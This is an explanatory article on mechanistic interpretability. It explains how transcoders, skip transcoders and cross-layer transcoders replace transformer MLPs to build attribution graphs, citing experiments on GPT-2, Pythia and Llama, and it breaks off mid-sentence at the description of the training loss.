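# Cross-layer transcoders and local replacement models as the basis for attribution graphs

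## What has to be traced inside a transformer

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes include the words of the prompt, units inside the model and the candidate outputs. Each arrow is labeled with a number for how much one node directly contributed to another. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into steps a person can follow. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, presented the technique with case studies on a small 18-layer model.

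One example prompt contains an invented name with an unfinished acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has three main paths. They start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", run through units that promote the first letter of each word in the right position, and end at the output "DAG".

Ameisen and colleagues compute the attribution graph on a local replacement model rather than on the original transformer. The replacement reproduces the original's activations exactly on the one prompt being studied, but some of its components are different. They use it because parts of the original can't be traced in the simple way that a graph requires.

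### One token through a layer

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

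Each layer updates the vector for the token "Digital" in the acronym prompt twice. First, attention copies in information from this and earlier positions and adds it to the stream. Then the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) reads the updated vector at this position only. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of input weights, which gives one number per neuron, and passes each number through a nonlinear function such as GeLU, a smooth curve that pushes most negative inputs towards zero. It then multiplies the results by a matrix of output weights and adds the product back to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

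Before each of these reads, the model normalizes the vector. In the usual version, layer normalization, it subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighbouring weight matrices. The divisor, called the normalization denominator, depends on the vector itself.

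After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. In the example, "DAG" has the highest logit.

Layers interact only by reading linearly from the residual stream and adding to it, so each layer connects directly to every later one. If an early MLP writes with the matrix W_out and a later one reads with W_in, then, ignoring normalization, the product W_in W_out gives the strength of the connection between each early neuron and each later one through the stream alone. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of such products virtual weights because the model doesn't store them as parameters. Edges in attribution graphs build on this idea.

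Reading the stream itself is much less promising. It has no preferred axes, because rotating it, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to stand for anything. The stream is also crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the same researchers count a hundred times as many neurons in the earlier layers as the stream has dimensions, and those neurons must communicate through it with as many neurons in the later layers.

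### Where an attention head looks and what it copies

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own result to the stream. For every pair of positions, a head computes a weight for how much the later position attends to the earlier one. These weights make up the attention pattern, A. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, the head's output at position i is

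h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The head multiplies each source vector by the value matrix W_V and then the output matrix W_O, and averages the results using the attention weights. The product W_O W_V is the core of what Elhage and colleagues call the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a position it attends to.

A separate computation, the QK circuit, produces the attention weights and so determines where the head attends. The head scores each pair of positions by the product x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j, where the query matrix W_Q applies to the attending position i and the key matrix W_K to the position j it might attend to. A softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, giving positive weights that add up to one.

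The split between the QK and OV circuits limits what a head can learn, as the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models show. A skip-trigram is a pattern in which an earlier word and the present word together raise the probability of a third. If a single head learns to promote both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit can make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", but the OV circuit copies the same information from "keep" in either case, so the head can't match each ending to its preposition.

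Suppose the attention pattern is fixed, and a head at the end of the acronym prompt puts a weight of 0.7 on "Digital" and 0.3 on "Group" (the numbers are invented). Its output is 0.7 W_O W_V x_Digital + 0.3 W_O W_V x_Group. Doubling the vector at "Digital" doubles its share of the output. If that vector is the sum of ten parts written by ten earlier components, its share splits into ten parts that add up to it exactly. In normal operation, doubling the vector at "Digital" would also change the attention scores, and with them the 0.7 and the 0.3, so neither property holds.

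Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the attention-only models they studied, with normalization set aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

The researchers acknowledged that those models were a simplification. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the researchers called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work.

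### Neurons, superposition and features

Neurons are the obvious units for describing an MLP. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a reason to be meaningful that the coordinates of the residual stream lack. In vision models, some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve. This seems to be rare in language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or under 2%, though this low figure may partly reflect GPT-4's limits as an explainer.

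The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in that space. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some features must overlap. When one feature is active, those that overlap with it also look slightly active, which is called interference.

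*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. The researchers generated artificial features, each zero most of the time, and trained a network to compress them into fewer dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. With five features, two dimensions and features that were always active, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the researchers made the features rarer, the networks began to store extra ones. In a run with twenty features and five dimensions, the extra features first appeared in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions.

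Two features can share a single dimension if they are rarely active together. Let their values f_1 and f_2 be non-negative, and store them as h = f_1 − f_2. If only the first is active, ReLU(h) returns f_1 exactly, and if only the second is active, ReLU(−h) returns f_2. The scheme fails only when both are active at once, which happens less often the rarer the features are. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits for two features in one dimension. As the features become sparser, the share of their variance that a ReLU readout misses shrinks towards zero, while every linear readout misses at least half of the variance of each. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse and the network can filter out the interference with a nonlinearity. Language seems a good candidate, since most things a text could be about are absent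 from any given sentence.

It is less settled how far this carries over to real language models, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what to generalize from their toy networks. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that a network could store its features exactly at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons, if those directions were rotated away from the neuron axes. Under either explanation, the practical remedy is to search for directions that are active on few inputs instead of looking at single neurons.

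The standard tool for that search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to copy its input under a penalty for using many hidden units at once. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an activation vector x goes in and two steps follow:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = M^T c

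Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the hidden units, which encourages the network to reconstruct each vector using few of them, and α sets the balance between the two. Each row of M is one direction in the learned dictionary. In an attribution graph, "feature" always means a unit of a trained dictionary of this general kind, whether or not it matches a true feature of the transformer.

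Cunningham and colleagues trained such dictionaries on two small models of the Pythia family. They had a language model write a description of each unit and scored the description by how well it predicted the unit's activity on other text. The dictionary units scored well above neurons and above directions from standard methods such as principal component analysis, although the advantage shrank with depth and almost vanished by the final layer. Some units were very specific. For example, one responded to apostrophes, and removing it from the residual stream mainly lowered the logit of a following "s".

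Scores like these deserve some suspicion. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and others, who found that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes SAEs that look monosemantic (one concept per unit) on existing metrics but still behave polysemantically. Ameisen and colleagues concede that current methods find features imperfectly, but argue that the results are interpretable enough to make circuits of such features worth studying.

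### Why contributions do not simply add up

Suppose, then, that the features are good enough. The remaining job is to say how much each one contributed to the next.

Tracing contributions would be trivial in a purely linear network. If a unit has activation 2 and connects to another with weight 3, it contributes 6 to that unit. The contributions to a unit add up exactly to its value. For an indirect route, one multiplies the activation by each weight along the way, and for several routes, one adds the products. This method requires no baseline and no rule for dividing credit.

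A transformer breaks this arithmetic in three places, the most familiar being the MLP nonlinearity. If a neuron outputs only the part of its input above 1, and two sources each supply 1, the output is 1. Removing either source reduces the output to 0, so each seems responsible for all of it, and the two contributions add up to twice the actual output. The same problem occurs in real neurons, although their activation curves are smoother.

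The attention softmax complicates tracing because a source position affects a head's output in two ways. The vector at "Digital" supplies content for the head to copy and also helps determine whether the head attends to that position. Since the attention weights must add up to one, a higher score for "Digital" lowers the weight on every other position, so one token's contribution depends on unrelated tokens.

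Normalization also has to be traced. Each time a layer reads the stream at a position, everything written there is divided by the same denominator, so removing one component changes the scale at which the layer reads all the others. This contributes to self-repair, in which the rest of a model makes up some of the loss when researchers disable part of it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributes a substantial fraction of the repair of direct effects, possibly 30%, to the change in the normalization factor alone. Researchers who ignored normalization would look for a backup mechanism to explain that fraction.

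The method of Ameisen and colleagues addresses each obstacle. It replaces the MLPs with a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so that contributions run from feature to feature without passing through neurons. It freezes attention patterns and normalization denominators at the values the original model computed on the prompt. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that each feature applies to its summed input, called its preactivation. For this prompt, the arithmetic of the linear network therefore holds up to that threshold.

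The MLPs are treated differently from the other two because freezing a neuron does not make it interpretable, so a graph drawn through frozen MLPs would still pass through polysemantic neurons. Freezing them as well would make the model linear on a single prompt. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* does this, holding the activation functions and the attention at the values they take on one input. The resulting linear system reproduces the model's output embedding for that input and has to be recomputed for every other.

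## Why the MLPs are replaced with transcoders

A graph drawn through frozen MLPs would have polysemantic neurons as its nodes. One way to avoid them is to keep the MLP and train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its input and another on its output, which would both give fairly readable features. But as Ameisen and colleagues put it, SAEs decompose representations rather than computations. They show which features are present at one place in the model, but not how the MLP computes the output features from the input features.

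### The path between two SAE features

Take a source feature that adds the direction d to an MLP's input, and a target feature that reads the MLP's output with the encoder vector e. If the source becomes slightly more active, the target's preactivation changes at the rate

Σ_n (e · w_out,n) g′(h_n) (w_in,n · d)

The sum runs over every neuron in the MLP. For neuron n, w_in,n and w_out,n are its input and output weights, h_n is its summed input, and g′(h_n) is the slope of the nonlinear function at that input. The weights are the same on every prompt, but the slopes vary because h_n depends on everything in the residual stream at that position.

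This sum has many terms. Even GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, and few of the terms drop out because SAE features tend to be dense combinations of neurons. The result also holds for only one input. Suppose that only two neurons matter, A with a weight product of +2 and B with −2. The source promotes the target with strength 2 on a prompt that activates only A, suppresses it just as strongly on a prompt that activates only B, and has no effect on it when both neurons are active.

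Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), illustrate the problem this causes with an example about surnames. If a researcher finds that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP drives some feature after it on one text, they still don't know whether English surnames would drive the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames would fail to drive it on other texts. Averaging over many texts gives a more general picture, but the average doesn't show how much the connection mattered on any one of them.

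### A sparse stand-in for the MLP

Their remedy is to train a second network that does the MLP's job by way of features. The transcoder receives the MLP's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z holds the feature activations. Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of feature i, which determines how active the feature is. Column i of W_dec is its decoder vector, which the transcoder adds to its output in proportion to that activation. Training minimizes

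‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The two terms work as they do in an SAE's loss, and λ sets the balance between them.

A transcoder is essentially an SAE trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, instead of reconstructing its own input. Its weights must therefore approximate what the MLP does. Researchers had suggested the idea before under names such as "MLP stretchers", but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore it in detail.

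A transcoder is an MLP with one hidden layer, which is far wider than the original MLP's and has only a few units active at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which traces circuits in the Qwen-3 models, uses transcoders with 163,840 features each. Researchers enforce sparsity in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which outputs zero unless the preactivation exceeds a threshold learned for each feature.

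Replacing an MLP with a transcoder swaps one nonlinear layer for another. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) explains that this is useful because the sparsity penalty gives the transcoder's hidden units an interpretable basis, so they can serve as nodes of the graph. The swap also makes the edges into those nodes linear. An edge between two SAE features on either side of an MLP passes through the nonlinear functions of thousands of neurons, whereas a transcoder feature's ReLU acts only after all its inputs have been summed, so the nonlinearity belongs to the node.

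### Separating the prompt from the weights

The linear arrows lead to a simple formula. Consider a target feature in the transcoder of a later layer. Its preactivation is the inner product of its encoder vector f_enc with the residual stream x at that position, plus a constant. The residual stream, in turn, is a sum:

x = embedding + attention outputs + outputs of all earlier MLPs

Now replace each earlier MLP output with its transcoder's reconstruction, which is a constant plus the sum of z_i f_dec,i over the features of that layer. Since the inner product of f_enc with a sum is the sum of the inner products, feature i contributes exactly one term to the target's preactivation:

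z_i (f_dec,i · f_enc)

The activation z_i depends on the prompt, but the inner product depends only on trained weights, so it can be computed without running the model. If the inner product is 0.5, a source contributes 2 on a prompt where its activation is 4, and 0.5 on a prompt where its activation is 1. The derivation ignores normalization, which also divides every term by a number that varies from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues call the activation input-dependent and the inner product input-invariant. The inner product is the virtual weight of Elhage and colleagues, with features in place of neurons.

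Activity can also reach the target from an earlier position through an attention head. In that case, the head's OV matrix goes between the two vectors, and the result is multiplied by the attention weight, which also depends on the prompt.

With transcoders, the researcher with the Polish surnames can rank all earlier features by their inner product with the later feature's encoder vector. This ranking shows which features could directly activate the later one, including features that were inactive on the text being studied. Ge and colleagues call this property edge invariance. By their description, if a feature's main contributor becomes active on a new input, one can largely expect the feature to be active again, unless something else now counteracts it.

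Dunefsky and colleagues apply the same method to the vocabulary. They take the inner product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's embedding, which measures how strongly that token would activate the feature directly, and call the resulting list of scores a de-embedding. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Eastern European, mostly Polish, surnames.

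However, the transcoder's fixed weights describe the original MLP only to the extent that the two compute the same thing. The experiments on how well transcoders fit the MLPs therefore matter as much as the algebra.

### How well the first transcoders worked

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small (120 million parameters) and two Pythia models (410 million and 1.4 billion parameters). They compared the transcoders with SAEs on two measures. The first was L0, the average number of features active per token. The second was how much worse the model predicted the next token when the output of a transcoder or SAE replaced the output of one MLP.

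At a given L0, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. This is a respectable result, since an SAE receives as input the same vector it has to reproduce. However, the comparison wasn't entirely fair to the SAEs, because the researchers lacked the computing power to tune the learning rate separately and used the rate they had tuned on transcoders for both. A small loss also shows only that the rest of the model can use the transcoder's output. The transcoder might still compute that output differently from the MLP.

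Researchers compared the interpretability of transcoder and SAE features by hand. They took 50 random transcoder features and 50 random features from an SAE for the MLP's input, all from one layer of Pythia-410M, and shuffled them together. For each feature, they looked for a pattern in the texts that activated it most, and made their judgment before checking which set it came from. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, which is not a meaningful difference with samples this small.

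Dunefsky and colleagues also tested whether they could work out what a feature does from the weights. In a series of blind case studies on GPT-2 small, they picked a random transcoder feature and tried to infer its meaning without reading any text that activated it. They could see which earlier features contributed to it, along with those features' weights and de-embeddings, but not the tokens of the prompt.

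One of these was feature 355 in layer 8. On the prompt the researchers chose, it was active at token 37, where the contributing features had semicolons at the top of their de-embeddings. A feature for years such as 1973 and 1967 contributed from token 36, and one for an opening parenthesis contributed from token 31. The contributor at token 35 was in layer 6, so the researchers followed its fixed weights back to the first layer. Its strongest inputs there were a feature for endings such as "kowski" and "chenko" and another for English names such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". The researchers could therefore use the weights to answer the earlier question about Polish and English surnames without running any more prompts.

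Before looking at the texts, the researchers guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons inside citations. The top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

### The greater-than circuit

Dunefsky and colleagues studied prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Hanna and others had already found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this task and had examined its neurons.

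The team ran all 100 prompts of this form, from 1700 to 1799, and selected the layer-10 transcoder features whose activation varied most. On these prompts, the features' main input came from first-layer features for two-digit numbers, through one attention head in layer 9. The fixed weights through that head also linked them to two-digit numbers. This was less predictable, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The most variable features were active on starting years in a certain range and raised the logits of the years after that range.

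They then asked whether features describe the circuit more compactly than neurons. They ranked both by variance over the prompts, kept only the top k in layer 10, set the others to zero, and measured how well the model still favored later years over earlier ones. For k below 24, the features did better. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, and reaching the same level took many more neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, because that feature raises the logits of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder didn't quite match the original model.

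The interpretability company Goodfire later used the task as a test in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, because its circuit is well understood and relies heavily on MLPs. Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers, on GPT-2 small.

### A parallel route to the same graph

Ge and colleagues, a team at Fudan University, developed transcoders at about the same time and also worked on GPT-2 small. They trained SAEs on the embeddings, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and used transcoders to get across the MLPs. With the attention pattern held fixed, each feature u then has an activation of the form

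a_u = ReLU(Σ_v k_vu a_v)

where v runs over the features and other terms that feed into it and k_vu is the weight of the connection. They call the result a linear computation graph. Only single steps are linear, because an indirect effect has to pass through the ReLU of every feature on the way.

One of their small examples shows how contributions add up in such a graph. An attention-output feature in GPT-2 small is active inside square brackets. On strings like "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a first-layer feature for opening brackets contributes 104% of its activation at the 1s, 103% at the 2 and 314% at the 3. A share can exceed 100% because other contributions are negative. At the 3, one bracket has already closed, and a feature for closing brackets cancels much of the opening-bracket feature's contribution.

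Their other addition is a way to cut a full graph down to a readable size. The usual procedure computes every node's contribution to the output and then deletes the small ones. Their version, *Hierarchical Attribution*, works backwards from the output and deletes a node as soon as its contribution falls below a threshold, so no earlier node gets credit for influence that ran through a deleted one. On 20 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", its graphs accounted for more of the logit of the right name than equally small graphs from the usual procedure.

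Ameisen and colleagues name both papers as the closest to their own. Their core method for constructing a graph is essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to cross-layer transcoders.

### Adding a skip connection

A later comparison was much more favorable to transcoders on readability and less so on fit. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained SAEs and transcoders on MLPs in four models. Their transcoders use TopK, a function that keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero, which fixes the number of active features directly. They also introduced the skip transcoder:

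f(x) = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2

The extra term, W_skip x, is a linear function of the input and is always active. It addresses a limit of sparse networks. While the same 32 features stay active, an ordinary transcoder's output can move in at most 32 directions, but a small change in an MLP's input can shift its output in many more. The skip matrix can model a dense linear part of the MLP's behavior, leaving the features to model the rest.

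To score readability, they had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each feature from example texts. The model then used the explanation to judge new examples. In the detection test it decides whether a text activates the feature, and in the fuzzing test whether the highlighted tokens are the ones on which the feature is active. The loss increase is again the damage to next-token prediction when the trained network stands in for the MLP's output. With 32 active features, they got these results:

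| Model | Fuzzing score, SAE | Fuzzing score, transcoder | Fuzzing score, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, transcoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

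The ordinary transcoder did slightly worse than the SAE on loss in Pythia 160M, and much worse with 64 active features (1.46% against 0.79%). This conflicts with the earlier finding that transcoders fit at least as well as SAEs. The earlier experiments used other models, a different way of enforcing sparsity and a learning rate that favored transcoders. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) states that transcoders are sometimes worse at reconstruction and that the skip connection fixes this, so it uses skip transcoders.

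The readability results also differ. Dunefsky and colleagues compared features by hand and found almost no gap between transcoders and SAEs, whereas Paulo and colleagues' automated fuzzing scores favor skip transcoders by about 4 to 12 points. Part of the reason may be that the hand comparison used an SAE for MLP inputs, while Paulo and colleagues used SAEs for MLP outputs. The automated test also covered about 500 features per network instead of 50.

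Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better for circuits because of their lower error, and thought the skip connection was unlikely to interfere, but they ran no circuit experiments. The skip connection keeps everything linear, but it would give a feature's output an additional route through the skip matrix of every MLP between the feature and its target. The inner product of two vectors would then no longer account for the whole connection, and no feature would represent what the skip matrix computes. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues have no skip connection.

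### Whether neurons would do

The factorization doesn't require a learned dictionary. Neurons could also serve as nodes, because their nonlinearity is inside the node and the virtual weight between two of them is fixed, as it is for transcoder features. The case for transcoders depends on the empirical claims that neurons are too hard to read and that a circuit needs too many of them.

Ameisen and colleagues had observed that neurons become easier to interpret at higher activations, so when they tested neurons as nodes, they set every neuron below a threshold to zero and counted only the rest. A higher threshold leaves nodes that are easier to interpret but discards more of the computation. They tried many thresholds and compared the results with transcoders on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability. Transcoders with one dictionary per layer did substantially better than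 the best results from thresholded neurons, and cross-layer transcoders did better still. To compare whole graphs, they used the threshold at which neurons score about as well on interpretability as their smallest transcoder dictionaries.

This measures how much of the model is preserved when neurons must be about as readable as features, not how well a graph of ordinary, unthresholded neurons would do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that the minimal comparison would keep the tracing method and only replace the transcoder features with neurons.

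Their own experiments use subject-verb agreement. Given "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and the score m is the difference between the two logits. To test a circuit, they keep its units as they are and set all the others to their average activation. They then compute

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does the job. They also check the reverse, that the behavior disappears when they remove the circuit and leave the rest.

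In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which is as compact as the circuits obtained from SAE features. This depended on two changes from earlier practice, one of which was using the activations of the MLP's hidden neurons instead of its output coordinates. That change made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. The output coordinates, which earlier comparisons had treated as neurons, come after the output weights and have no more reason to be meaningful than the coordinates of the residual stream.

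The other change was to score each neuron's importance with a method called RelP. It freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators, as attribution graphs do, and also part of each neuron's activation function. This simplifies the model enough that one backward pass gives every neuron a share of the output, and the shares add up. In models like Llama, each neuron multiplies two values computed from the input, so RelP halves the credit at that step to avoid counting it twice. The researchers used the frozen model only to choose the neurons, then tested the circuits on the original model.

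For the greater-than result, Dunefsky and colleagues picked neurons by how much their activation varied, not by their effect on the output. A better ranking could have made the neurons look more compact there too, given how much the choice of scoring method affected Arora and colleagues' results.

As for readability, Arora and colleagues repeated a case study Anthropic had done with cross-layer transcoders. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their tracing selected 257 neurons in a Llama model, from which they hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched those of the earlier study, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the activations up or down changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons,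 for instance, the model named the capital of a different state.

Still, 23 out of 257 is a small selection. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that their method needs better ways to group and describe them. Their main benchmark also compares neurons with SAEs, not transcoders, and counts the units that one grammatical behavior depends on. The neurons in a small circuit can still each respond to several unrelated things.

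The two comparisons are therefore compatible. Arora and colleagues show that neurons are much better units for circuits than most researchers had assumed, and using them introduces no reconstruction error. At a matched level of readability, however, trained features preserve more of the computation, as Ameisen and colleagues show. They still expect that graphs made from raw neurons "will yield plenty of interesting insights", but consider training a dictionary worthwhile because it makes the circuits simpler and easier to interpret.

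## How a cross-layer transcoder differs from one transcoder per layer

The simplest way to use transcoders is to train one for each MLP, with features that write only to the output of the layer they read from. With these per-layer transcoders (PLTs), however, the same concept tends to reappear in layer after layer.

A cross-layer transcoder has features that read at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues show how this differs from using per-layer transcoders with the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". In the graph built from per-layer transcoders, one path of length seven consists entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. This chain collapses into Copenhagen features in layer 1 when the graph is built from a cross-layer transcoder.

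A long chain takes more work to read and breaks more easily. If the PLT for one layer has no Copenhagen feature, the researcher can't trace the path back any further. If each of the seven PLTs independently had a 90% chance of containing the required feature, the whole chain would be intact less than half the time.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the same redundancy. The team tried to build dictionaries covering several layers by pooling features already trained on single layers, but the pools contained features from different layers that represented more or less the same concept.

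### Joint computation and amplification

One proposed cause of the repetition is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers compute a feature jointly. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, describes neighboring layers as "almost parallel branches". Layer 5, for example, reads everything layer 4 read, plus whatever layer 4 added. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can split a single step between the neurons of two layers. The feature would then be spread over neurons in several layers, rather than over several neurons in one layer as in ordinary superposition.

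The other proposed cause is amplification. The residual stream tends to grow as each layer adds to it, so normalization divides everything in it by an increasingly large number. Suppose an early layer writes "Copenhagen" with strength 1 into a stream of length 10. If the stream has grown to length 50 by a late layer, that layer receives a fifth of the original signal. The layers in between can prevent this by writing "Copenhagen" again, until its strength is 5. Ameisen and colleagues treat amplification as the most extreme case of cross-layer superposition.

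Joint computation and amplification should look different in a per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph. If two layers jointly compute one step, their features appear side by side and receive input from the same earlier features. Amplification produces a chain, because each layer takes the earlier layers' output as input. Merging side-by-side features loses little, but merging a chain removes steps that the original model may take, and researchers dispute how much this distorts the graphs.

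The evidence so far doesn't show which cause is more common. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a single dictionary on all the layers of a model, most features were strongest in one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. We would expect this pattern from joint computation, but the researchers point out that a feature produced in one layer and amplified in the next could look the same. Ameisen and colleagues cite the shorter paths in CLT graphs as evidence that layers collaborate, but shorter paths are also compatible with both causes.

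### Crosscoders

The dictionary that Lindsey and colleagues trained was a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads from and writes to several layers at once. If a^l is the model's activation vector at layer l, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc^l a^l + b_enc)

â^l = W_dec^l f + b_dec^l

Each crosscoder feature has one activation but a separate encoder vector and decoder vector for every layer. It counts as the same feature across layers because it is active on the same inputs. Yun and others had earlier fitted one dictionary to all layers, but they required each feature to keep the same direction throughout, so their method would miss changes in direction between layers. In the crosscoder, feature directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature was strong.

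Lindsey and colleagues expected crosscoders to simplify circuits, and gave a hypothetical example. Two features persist through five layers of the residual stream, and the MLPs in the middle combine them into a third, which persists through three layers. Separate SAEs for each layer would need 13 features to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. Many of the arrows in the SAE circuit diagram would only show a feature causing itself one layer later.

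One experiment tested whether crosscoders find structure shared across layers by comparing a crosscoder trained on the residual stream of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss. But one crosscoder feature takes as much compute to train as 18 SAE features, and at large compute budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

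That loss penalizes a feature separately for every layer it writes to. When the researchers instead counted each active feature once for the whole model, the crosscoder had a very large advantage. This count is more relevant to attribution graphs because every active feature is a node that someone may have to interpret.

A crosscoder that reads from all layers is poorly suited to tracing causes, because a feature's activation can depend on layers later than the ones it is supposed to explain. The researchers therefore tried a "weakly causal" version, in which each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. It used compute slightly more efficiently than the full crosscoder and slightly less efficiently than the SAEs. They also tried restricting each feature to a window of neighboring layers to save compute, but found no window size that gave an especially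 good tradeoff.

A CLT feature still reads at one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones, but the CLT reconstructs MLP outputs instead of the residual stream, so it doesn't have to reproduce information that the stream just carries along. Lindsey and colleagues reported only preliminary experiments with CLTs, and Ameisen and colleagues published the full method five months later.

### One encoder and many decoders

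Consider a model with L layers, and a CLT with N features in each. At layer ℓ, the CLT takes the residual stream vector x^ℓ and computes the activations of that layer's features:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

This step is the same as in a PLT. The difference is in the reconstruction of the MLP output, which uses the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ'=1}^{ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ'→ℓ} a^{ℓ'}

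For layer 3, this sum is W_dec^{1→3} a^1 + W_dec^{2→3} a^2 + W_dec^{3→3} a^3. A set of PLTs is the special case in which every decoder matrix is zero except those from a layer to itself.

Each feature's activation is computed once, at its own layer, and then multiplied by a separate decoder vector for each later layer. If a Copenhagen feature in layer 1 has activation 2, it adds twice its layer-5 decoder vector to the reconstructed MLP output at layer 5. The original layer-5 MLP would instead compute its output from the residual stream at layer 5. The feature's activation and its contributions to later layers are all at the same token position.

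Training a cross-layer transcoder adjusts the features of all layers together. If features in layer 1 already predict part of layer 5's MLP output, the features in layer 5 only have to supply the rest. A per-layer transcoder, however, has to reconstruct its MLP's whole output with its own features.

The training loss is the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

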